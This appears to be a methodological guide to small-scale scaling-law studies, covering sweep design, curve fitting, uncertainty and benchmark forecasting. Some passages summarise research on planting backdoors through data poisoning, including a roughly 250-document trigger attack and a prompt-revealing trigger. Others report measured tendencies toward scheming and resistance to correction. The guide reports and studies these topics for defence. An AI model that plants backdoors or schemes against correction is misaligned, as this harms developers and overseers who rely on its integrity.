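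Task scores are much less stable than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared eight seeds for 1.3B models trained on 100 billion tokens, and most benchmark accuracies varied greatly while perplexity stayed fairly steady. Fixing the data order didn't remove the variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found outlier runs among repeated trainings of the Pythia models. Safety researchers mostly measure behaviour, so they have more reason to repeat runs than people who study loss.

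When full replication is too expensive, a researcher can repeat only the comparison that the conclusion depends on. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) ran three seeds for its main 3B configuration and one for everything else. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the three seeds, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain. A claim that a method makes no difference also needs repeats. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) ran three seeds for nearly every comparison, and could rule out that one of the constraints it tested improved loss by more than 0.0025 at 3.1B.

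The best configuration in a search over hundreds is usually good, but its measured loss is also a little low by chance. Retraining it with new seeds gives a fairer estimate.

### The model to hold out

The held-out model should be larger than every model in the fit, because the sweep is meant to predict results at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues used their 67M and 134M models to decide on details of the method, which left the 268M models as the independent test. In a sweep of only three sizes, holding out the largest leaves two for the fit. A straight line passes through any two points, so the held-out result is the only evidence that the trend is straight.

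A badly tuned held-out model can miss the prediction even when the trend is correct. To guard against this, Lourie and colleagues ran 64 configurations at 268M parameters. Porian and colleagues trained a single 901M model with the settings their power laws recommended, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. This tested the settings and the trend together, so if the loss had missed the curve, they would have had to find out which was wrong.

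### Several experiments in one training run

Many safety questions concern a small part of the training data, such as whether a few poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) showed in *Train Once, Answer All* that several experiments on such questions can share one training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, a fully open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and made ten modifications, nearly all to the data. Together these affected 1.8% of the tokens. The run took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6pd formula, a tenth of what ten separate runs would have taken.

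Five of Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the original findings. In one, the model learned to reveal its prompt when given a trigger phrase. The modifications otherwise hardly affected the model, whose accuracy on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original model at the same stage. They also trained versions with 179M, 546M and 2.7B parameters, which made each experiment a small size sweep. The prompt attack worked even at 179M, but training on maths problems produced reasoning ability only from 546M upwards.

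The method fails if one experiment changes the outcome of another. To check for this in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained checkpoint and, for each experiment, trained it briefly on a mix containing about 1% of that experiment's data, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. When they applied this test to ordinary benchmarks, they found clear interference. Training on the answers to an easy science benchmark raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points. They found no interference among their own ten experiments, though the test wasn't suitable for the one on verbatim memorisation.

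They advise against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large share of the data. For example, two methods for making a model more honest should be tested in separate runs, and a method that filters out a substantial part of the training set should have its own run. All the experiments in a run also share one seed, so an unlucky seed could affect every result.

### Dividing the compute

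A single 1B run takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134M or 1,024 at 34M. That is enough for a complete sweep like Lourie and colleagues' experiment, with thorough tuning at the sizes used for the fit and much lighter tuning at larger sizes.

| Model size | Cost of one run, in 4M runs | Number of runs | Share of one 1B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 1 | 256 | 0.4% |
| 8M | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |
| 17M | 16 | 256 | 6.3% |
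| 34M | 64 | 256 | 25% |
| 67M | 256 | 16 | 6.3% |
| 134M | 1,024 | 16 | 25% |
| 268M | 4,096 | 4 | 25% |

The total comes to 89% of the compute for a single 1B run, or about 1.9 such runs if every configuration is trained at eight data budgets. FLOP counts understate how long the smallest models take to train, because these models can't keep a modern GPU busy. A 4M run at 32 tokens per parameter would take an A100 about eleven seconds at its rated speed, but a real run takes much longer. Timing one run at each size before settling the plan gives a better estimate of how long the sweep will take.

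Equal numbers of runs at the four smallest sizes are simple but probably wasteful. Lourie and colleagues derive a better division from two facts. An error at one size shifts the prediction for the target by that error times a factor h, called the leverage, which is largest at the ends of the range. More tuning runs shrink the error, at the rate given by the effective number of hyperparameters. Minimising the total error for a fixed budget gives the number of runs M at each size:

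M = (k|h|A / (γn))^(γ/(γ+2))

Here n is the compute needed for one run at a given model size, A measures how widely losses vary at that size, and k is a constant, the same for all sizes, chosen so that the plan uses exactly the full budget.

This example uses the four sizes from 4M to 34M, with the next doubling, 67M, as the target. The leverages are −½, 0, ½ and 1. Like Lourie and colleagues' example, it assumes that γ is 2 at the two smaller sizes and 1 at the two larger, and that losses have the same spread at every size. With a budget equal to one 134M run, the rule gives about 102 runs at 4M, 14 at 17M and 11 at 34M, plus a single run at 8M to keep that size in the fit. The 11 runs at 34M use 68% of the compute.

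These numbers include only draws that land near the optimum, where the formula for the error holds. In Lourie and colleagues' own search, about 7 to 12% of draws at these sizes did, so a search as broad as theirs would need roughly ten times as many runs. The rule also treats the scaling law as a straight line on logarithmic axes, but a real law flattens towards its irreducible error, and a researcher who trains very few 8M models is less likely to notice the bend. Lourie and colleagues leave carrying out the protocol to future work.

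Another approach is to choose each run after seeing the results so far. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) begin with a few of the runs that need the least compute and fit the scaling law from many starting points. This can produce several curves that match the data but give different predictions at the target. Their method then picks the run that should most reduce the uncertainty at the target, after a penalty for the compute it uses. On 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of study, it often came close to the accuracy of a fit to all the runs while using about 10% of the compute. In these tests, the method chose from fixed pools of possible runs. A researcher starting a new sweep has to build that pool first, and no selection method can make up for leaving out the good hyperparameters.

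## Fitting the trend and stating its uncertainty

After the last run of a sweep, the researcher fits a curve to the results, extends it to the target size and estimates how wrong the prediction could be. Standard statistics can account for random variation between runs. In a long extrapolation, the greater danger is that the curve has the wrong shape or levels off at the wrong height, and the usual error formulas don't cover this.

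### What the scaling law means

The curve is usually the scaling law used to plan the sweep, for a well-tuned model with p parameters and d training tokens:

L(p, d) = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

The irreducible error E is above zero because nobody could predict every next word of a text, however much they had read. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

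Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants from 240 of the runs behind Hoffmann and colleagues' original version of the law. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. At 20 tokens per parameter, the law then predicts these losses:

| Parameters | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss | Irreducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
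| 70M | 0.90 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 50% |
| 1B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 72% |
| 16B | 0.14 | 0.13 | 2.08 | 87% |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 97% |

The largest models in the data had about 16 billion parameters, so the last row is an extrapolation.

### Reading a slope on logarithmic axes

The excess loss is the part of the loss above E. If it follows a power law, it forms a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic, because log(A/p^α) = log A − α log p. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that a tenfold increase in scale multiplies the excess loss by 10^−α. For the parameter term above, that factor is 0.45, so making a model ten times larger leaves 45% of the excess loss caused by its limited size.

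When a fixed compute budget is split optimally between parameters and data, a 1% increase in either lowers the loss by the same amount, so αA/p^α = βB/d^β. The excess loss is then a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α + β), or 0.178 with Besiroglu and colleagues' values. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute.

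Many papers instead draw a straight line through a plot of the raw loss, which curves because the raw loss includes E. The slope at any point is the true slope times the reducible share of the loss, which in the table falls from 50% at 70M parameters to 13% at 16B. A straight line therefore gives an exponent that is too small and depends on which model sizes the researcher trained. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six Pythia models with and without E, and the two exponents differed by nearly a factor of two.

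Subtracting an estimate of E first doesn't fully solve the problem. An error of 0.02 in the loss is about 3% of the excess over E at 1B parameters but a third of it at a trillion. *(Mis)Fitting* advises against fitting a straight line to logarithms because taking logs exaggerates errors in small values. Fitting all the constants directly to the measured losses is safer.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher measures how often models admit that they don't know the answer to an unanswerable question. Five models, with 10^7, 10^7.5, 10^8, 10^8.5 and 10^9 parameters, admit this on 25.1%, 24.8%, 30.0%, 35.2% and 34.9% of the questions. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.06, or six percentage points, per tenfold increase in parameters. The results scatter around this line with a standard deviation σ of 0.02.

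The standard error of the line's height at a target size x* is

σ √(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, n is the number of sizes (5), x̄ is the average of their logarithms (8), and Sxx is the sum of the logarithms' squared distances from that average (2.5). The first term under the root comes from uncertainty in the line's overall height. The second comes from uncertainty in its slope and grows with distance from the middle of the data.

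| Target size | Predicted share | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0.36 | 0.015 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| 10^12 | 0.54 | 0.051 | 0.38 to 0.70 |

The half-widths of these intervals are about 0.05 and 0.16. Each is 3.18 standard errors rather than the usual 1.96, because fitting a line's two parameters to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The slope has a standard error of σ/√Sxx, about 0.013, so its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10 per tenfold increase. The trend is probably upward, but its steepness is very uncertain.

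These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the fitted line, and a single new model also has its own noise. Adding 1 to the terms under the square root accounts for that noise and increases the half-widths to 0.08 and 0.18. A researcher comparing one held-out model with the prediction should use the wider interval.

A sixth model with 10^10 parameters would cut the line's half-width at 10^12 from 0.16 to about 0.09, if the noise stayed the same. But at 20 tokens per parameter, it would take a hundred times as much compute as the 10^9 model.

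The calculation assumes that the line stays straight for another three powers of ten. If the share levelled off at 0.36 just above a billion parameters, the true value at 10^12 would lie outside the interval, and no one could have detected this from the five measurements.

### Why irreducible error dominates long extrapolations

Researchers know that pretraining loss levels off, but not at what value. This is why Lourie and colleagues' independent fits, each based on four sizes with 128 runs per size, agreed near the data but diverged far from it.

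The fits can agree near the data because the constants compensate for one another. A curve with too low a value of E can still pass through the measured points if its excess loss shrinks more slowly. At much larger sizes, the excess loss is almost gone, but the error in E remains. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, E has a standard error of 0.03, while the whole excess loss at a trillion parameters is only 0.06. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit had an E of 1.69, and it predicts a loss at a trillion parameters that is 0.08 lower than the newer fit's, a difference larger than the newer fit's entire excess loss at that size.

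Better fitting software can't remove this ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) made artificial data and found two curves whose misfit was within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. In four published sets of runs, curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit differed 14-fold to 146-fold. Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's misfit was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

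These ratios are large partly because the loss curves flatten at larger scales. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes about 8% more compute at a billion parameters but 2.7 times the compute at a trillion. A forecast that predicts the loss accurately can therefore be nearly useless for estimating the compute needed to reach it.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the curve's constants into boxes, calculates a limit on how well any curve in each box could fit, and discards the boxes that can't contain a nearly optimal one. This gives guaranteed bounds on the range, which shows whether curves that fit almost equally well make very different forecasts. The range isn't a confidence interval, because the researcher chooses how much extra misfit to allow.

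### Intervals for a curved law

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval for a curved law. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and refits the law to it. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the uncertainty from having this particular set of runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues, using 4,000 bootstrap samples, got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that the original precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500. The original interval was too narrow because the optimiser had stopped too early, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values in each refit. *Automated High-Precision Extraction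 and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the original solution, a common shortcut. An interval that seems too narrow for the number of runs is a reason to check the fitting code.

Researchers should also state which sources of uncertainty an interval covers. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for its prediction errors on held-out runs, and states that these intervals exclude uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws.

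Held-out runs can test the shape of the curve as well as its constants. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) used them to choose between two formulas, and the formula with an irreducible error term predicted them better. Lourie and colleagues' main law, fitted on models of up to 34M parameters, had a typical error of 0.004 bits per character at 268M, which is good evidence for an eightfold extrapolation in model size.

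### A case study: pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie and colleagues' comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers shows what a small-scale study can still conclude under these limits. Each block of a transformer calculates an update F(x) and adds it to its input x. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the result of the addition, and later designs normalised the input of F instead:

post-norm: Norm(x + F(x))

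pre-norm: x + F(Norm(x))

The difference matters most in deep models. Training sends a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through the network. In pre-norm, the gradient has a direct path through the additions, while in post-norm it must pass through every normalisation. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a normalisation can shrink the gradient when the values entering the normalisation vary widely. If each normalisation removed 10% of the gradient reaching it, about 0.004% would remain after the 96 normalisations of a 48-layer model.

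Lourie and colleagues trained 128 pre-norm configurations at each of 4M, 34M and 134M parameters. For post-norm, which is harder to tune, they trained 511 at 4M, 512 at 34M and 128 at 134M. Together, these runs took about as much compute as training 4.6 models with a billion parameters. Post-norm received more tuning at the two smaller sizes, so unequal tuning effort is unlikely to explain pre-norm's lead there.

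They then asked four diagnostic questions before comparing the designs:

1. **Was the tuning thorough?** Near the best settings, the losses from a random search should follow a known statistical pattern. Both designs showed it, but at 134M, for the longest training runs, Lourie and colleagues could fit it to the best half of the pre-norm runs and only the best tenth of the post-norm runs.
2. **Will larger models be easier to tune?** As pre-norm models grew, their losses gathered in a clear peak near the best value. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs stayed in a second peak at a worse loss.
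3. **Does loss still track capability?** It did on the few easy tasks they checked, so a comparison of losses was reasonable.
4. **Does a scaling law appear?** Lourie and colleagues fitted the law at 4M and 34M and tested it at 134M. It predicted pre-norm very well and post-norm less well, probably because post-norm needed still more tuning.

Finally, they fitted the law to all three sizes. As described earlier, pre-norm leads within the measured range, but it keeps its lead beyond that range only if both designs share one irreducible error, E. Under that assumption, its advantage grew with compute. The 134M test didn't show whether E is shared or separate, because both versions of the law predicted the result about equally well.

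The argument for a shared E is that E describes how unpredictable the text is, and both designs learned from the same text. But a fitted E also absorbs the design's own limits, and *(Mis)Fitting* cites work from 2017 in which better architectures changed only the irreducible loss. A shared E is a reasonable default, but researchers should state that their forecast depends on it. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) goes further in comparing image-and-text models with and without a separate image encoder. It assumes a shared E, then refits both laws with different values of E and reports how the exponents and the crossover point change.

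Lourie and colleagues also counted post-norm's tuning difficulty against it. Later results at larger sizes support their choice of pre-norm over plain post-norm. In *SpanNorm* (2026), a 128-layer plain post-norm model with 6.5 billion parameters failed early in training. That model is nearly fifty times the size of the largest one in the case study. The failure limits plain post-norm's practical use, but it doesn't show how a perfectly tuned post-norm model would compare.

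Pre-norm doesn't beat every design that normalises after the addition. Trochelmann and colleagues compared several 48-layer models and reported the best of three seeds for each. Plain post-norm reached a perplexity of 24.8 and pre-norm 20.2, while KiteNorm, a post-norm design that scales down each update and penalises large variation, reached 19.1. Keel, the modified post-norm design from *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, was about level with pre-norm. KiteNorm also beat pre-norm at 1.3 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 14.9 against 15.5 when each used its best learning rate. The small-scale study correctly ranked the two designs it tested, but it couldn't rule out that an improved post-norm design would do better.

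### What to report

A reader can judge an extrapolation only if the paper gives the details behind it. For the invented example, with an equally invented held-out model, the essential details would fit in a short table:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sizes | Five, from 10M to 1B parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, with one seed and 64 tuning configurations each |
| Slope | +0.06 per tenfold increase in parameters |
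| Interval | 0.02 to 0.10 (95%), covering noise between runs but not the choice of a straight line |
| Fitting range | 10M to 1B, with no sizes dropped |
| Held-out error | 0.02 at 3.2B (predicted 0.39 ± 0.09, measured 0.41) |
| Reach | Up to about 10B parameters, with no claim about larger models |

The 10B limit is a judgement, and *(Mis)Fitting* found no consensus on how far a scaling law remains accurate. Lourie and colleagues' held-out test supports extrapolating loss roughly tenfold, but behavioural measures may require a shorter extrapolation. The held-out prediction is most convincing when the researcher publishes it before training the larger model, as the Delphi scaling study did.

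Most papers report less than this. Of the 51 that *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed, 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 released analysis code and 17 provided scores or checkpoints. Most reported no meaningful test of their law. Releasing a table of every run's size, tokens, settings and loss would let others fit a different curve to the data. Besiroglu and colleagues had no such table for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, so they had to estimate each loss from the colour of a dot in a figure.

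## Trends in behaviour, risk and benchmark scores

Researchers can extrapolate pretraining loss because it changes smoothly with scale. Safety researchers more often want to extrapolate a test score or how often a model behaves a certain way, such as complying with a harmful request. These quantities can stay flat across every model size a researcher can train and then jump at larger sizes, or they can change direction. Lourie and colleagues found usable scaling laws in models of a few million parameters, but they fitted loss rather than scores or behaviour.

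### Thresholds and the choice of measure

Suppose a maths problem takes ten steps and a model has to get every step right. Three models of increasing size get any single step right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the steps are independent, the models solve 0.1%, 2.8% and 35% of the problems. Accuracy per step rises evenly, but the score rises sharply only at the largest size. A researcher who had only the two smaller models could easily conclude that scale hardly helps.

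*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tracked checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, on several standard tasks. No 3B checkpoint scored above chance, but the 7B and 13B models did by the end of training. The paper's method was to fine-tune small models on the task and use the results to predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning.

The format of a question also affects how smooth the trend looks. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of putting MMLU's multiple-choice questions to a model. When the model picked a letter, scale explained 28% of the variation in its loss on the answers. When it had to continue the question with the full text of the answer, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. A mixed format, which showed the options and scored the letter and text together, kept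 most of both advantages, with scale explaining 61% of the variation and a best accuracy of 81.3%.

Whether a pattern appears across models can depend on how success is defined. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded when models first reached 80% accuracy on each of a set of simple tasks, and the order of the tasks was similar in every pair of models. When the threshold was set relative to each model's best score, the agreement dropped substantially. A weak model can reach most of its maximum score early while still performing poorly on the task.

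### Do benchmark scores scale predictably?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report the most pessimistic count, with only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improving predictably. They took the tasks from an earlier study that had reported regular scaling, plotted each score against the models' loss, and sorted the curves into six shapes.

| Shape | Score as the loss improves | What a sweep of small models would suggest |
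|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises with little scatter | The right trend |
| Noisy | Rises with wide scatter | The right direction, given enough runs |
| Breakthrough | Flat, then a sudden rise, then flat again | No effect of scale |
| Trendless | Flat, or lost in noise | Nothing |
| Inverse | Falls | A decline, which may or may not continue |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | Either direction, depending on where the sweep stops |

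Inverse scaling can turn into a U-shaped trend, in which the score falls and then recovers as models get larger. This could happen when a question has a tempting wrong answer. The smallest models guess, medium-sized models are capable enough to be misled, and the largest models answer correctly. Extrapolating from a sweep that ends among the medium-sized models would then wrongly predict that scores keep falling, and a narrow confidence interval around the slope would not rule out this error.

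The scaling trend for the same task can also differ between studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one set of models and followed a clean scaling law in another. The two studies used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two training datasets for a reading test, the one that looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

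The 39% figure shows that a researcher has to establish a trend for the task at hand before extrapolating it. It isn't the probability that a new behaviour will scale predictably, because the three researchers judged the shapes by eye and the 46 tasks are not a random sample.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found much more regularity a few months later. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17B parameters and fitted each benchmark score directly to training compute:

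−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, for example, a score of 1% rises to 10%, then 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%.

A formula fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP predicted benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, predicting the score directly gave an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 to 4.7 for predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss. The two-step method often fitted the existing data well, but errors in the first step grew in the second.

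The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model with one recipe, on data that included maths and code, and kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed for their main law. They chose twelve popular benchmarks and fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, which removes the flat start of a breakthrough curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho kept the flat parts and included tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and very mixed collection. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on plain web text instead, the scores for maths and code stayed at chance. They conclude that scores become predictable only above a threshold that depends on the task, and only for a fixed data mix. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods for predicting scores had not been tried on hard reasoning tasks such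 as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

The main obstacle for academics is the amount of compute a model needs before its benchmark scores start to rise. On the Delphi ladder, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, GSM8K scores stay near zero until about 10^22 FLOP. Training one model with 10^22 FLOP would take four months to a year and a half on a machine with four A100s.

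### Lifting small models off the floor

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around the floor by giving the models help. In one version of their method, the prompt contains a worked solution with some of its words hidden, and the hint level H is the share of words left visible. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They could therefore fit one curve to both:

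accuracy ≈ σ(β₁ log C + β₂ H + β₃)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The full version also has constants for the floor and the ceiling. Small models with hints supply the data for the fit, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model without help.

The best forecast for Delphi used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. This forecast used only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and came within 3 points of the 25.9% that the 10^23 FLOP model scored on GSM8K. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP barely improved its prediction. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

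The Delphi result extrapolates a thousandfold in compute from models that could each be trained on four A100s in less than a week, which is the kind of extrapolation an academic group needs. But it covers only one target model on one benchmark, and the method needs either a worked solution or a stronger model to supply partial hints. It is less clear what would count as a partial hint for a behaviour such as deceiving an overseer.

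### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

A researcher may care less about the level of a score than about whether one group of users, or one kind of risk, is falling behind or pulling ahead. Held and colleagues fit the gap itself. If the error on each of two test sets is a power law in scale F, their ratio is one too:

G(F) = E_treatment / E_baseline = γF^Δβ

The constant γ describes the initial gap, and Δβ describes how the gap changes. A negative Δβ means that the treatment set, the one of interest, improves faster than the baseline. The ratio cancels anything that affects both sets equally. Held and colleagues interpret the sign of Δβ only when it is significant in a bootstrap test.

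"Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs" uses 255 models, 85 trained on each of three datasets, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. At each budget, it compares several splits between model size and data and uses the best one.

Losses on different academic subjects converged. With the Nemotron-CC dataset, loss on MMLU's science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the range, while loss on the humanities questions fell from 3.16 to an expected 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and engineering loss dropped from 1.29 to 1.03, a Δβ of about −0.05. The humanities gap shrank from 29% to less than 5% with CommonPile, and from 21% to 12% with DCLM, a filtered web collection.

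The formula does not level off at equality. Extrapolated another two powers of ten, it gives a Nemotron-CC ratio of 0.83, which would make the humanities much easier than science. The law has no term for irreducible error, and that omission matters over a long extrapolation, as it does for ordinary loss curves. It is safe to conclude from these results that the gap is closing, but not to forecast its size at 10^22 FLOP.

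Loss fell for all regional varieties of written English as compute increased, but the gap to US English narrowed for some and widened for others. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canadian English and hardly changed for Singaporean. It widened by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Sri Lankan English and by 0.3 to 0.8 for Nigerian. Varieties with more English speakers online when the texts were collected tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. With DCLM, Canadian English had a larger gap than Sri Lankan English below about 3 × 10^19 FLOP and a smaller one above it, so a comparison at one small size would have been misleading about which gap is larger at higher compute. Making the model larger changed the gaps, but training a fixed 40M model on more data left them almost unchanged.

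The third test used Anthropic's questionnaires about risky behaviour by AI systems, 154 datasets in all. Held and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gave to the answers matching the risky behaviour. That probability rose with compute for self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. For scheming and for incorrigibility, meaning resistance to correction, it was flat or fell:

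| Training data | Scheming, change per tenfold compute | Incorrigibility, change per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 points | −0.03 points |
| DCLM | −0.06 points | −0.29 points |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 points | −0.39 points |

Held and colleagues interpret this as a split between risks that grow with competence and adversarial risks that pretraining alone doesn't produce. The evidence about adversarial risks is weak. Models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP have around a billion parameters and may not understand a question about scheming, in which case the flat line is a floor effect. Even the steepest slope, extrapolated to 10^26 FLOP, would change the probability by little more than two points. Agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire also doesn't show that a model would act on it, especially if the model has had no post-training.

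### A flat trend: the poisoning study

Some experiments find that scale makes no difference. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how many malicious documents in the training data it takes to plant a hidden behaviour. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the attack harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. The alternative was that the attack's success depends on the absolute number of malicious documents.

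To separate the two, Souly and colleagues kept the number of malicious documents fixed while the model and its clean data grew. They trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, to vary the amount of data without changing the model size. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of the eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 malicious documents, using three random seeds for each, for 72 models in total.

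The planted behaviour was harmless: the model switched to gibberish after a trigger phrase. It was chosen because it could be measured straight after pretraining, by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 counted as success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise ended above 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model, so the percentage fell more than twentyfold with no loss of effect. If the required percentage were constant, the 13B model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

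The flat trend is uncertain because the study tried only three numbers of documents. The true minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so it could have grown at most 2.5-fold between 600M and 13B parameters undetected. In that worst case, the minimum would rise with model size to the power 0.3, and a trillion-parameter model would need less than four times as many documents as a 13B model. The old assumption of a fixed percentage would require 77 times as many, so even the worst case contradicts it.

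This argument depends on the wide range of model sizes. With only the 600M and 2B models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same reasoning would have allowed a power of 0.76, not far from the 1 that a fixed percentage implies. The 13B runs took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, far beyond an academic budget, and the study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and academic partners.

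The result doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model. The bound depends on the trend continuing above 13B parameters, and developers of larger models filter their data and add long stages of post-training. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a different behaviour and found that more training on clean data slowly weakened it. They saw the same dependence on the absolute number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned an 8B Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to one behaviour or one stage of training. More complex behaviours could still depend on scale differently. The result is most useful as a reason to doubt that size alone protects a model.

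### Using models that already exist

Observational scaling laws require no training. The researcher collects released models from many developers and looks for a pattern in their scores. This gives far more data points over a far wider range than any academic sweep. However, developers differ greatly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so compute alone is a poor predictor.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put a measure of general capability between compute and the behaviour of interest. They gathered eight standard benchmark scores for 77 base models, meaning models without post-training, from 21 families. Three weighted combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the differences between models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. With a single combination S for simplicity,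 their model is

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + bS

Each family f has its own constants θ and ν, but all families share a and b, which link capability to the score y on a new task. Ten times the compute raised the first combination by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family but only 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and tested it on 30 larger ones. For tasks on which ability seems to appear suddenly, capability predicted the larger models' performance much better than compute did. On two-digit multiplication, where they used a lower compute cutoff, the typical error was 35 points when predicting from compute and 10 when predicting from capability. They also published predictions in May 2024, which held up well that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. A researcher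 can get similar results by testing 10 to 20 well-chosen models, but the forecast for a future model depends on how capable that model turns out to be.

Most released models have had post-training, which changes scores without changing pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a capability boundary instead of an average. The boundary is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute stay below. It approximates the score a base model with that much compute can reach with good post-training. In data from about 7,000 models, an S-shaped curve in log compute describes the boundary well. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 83% for following instructions and 54% for hard maths problems.

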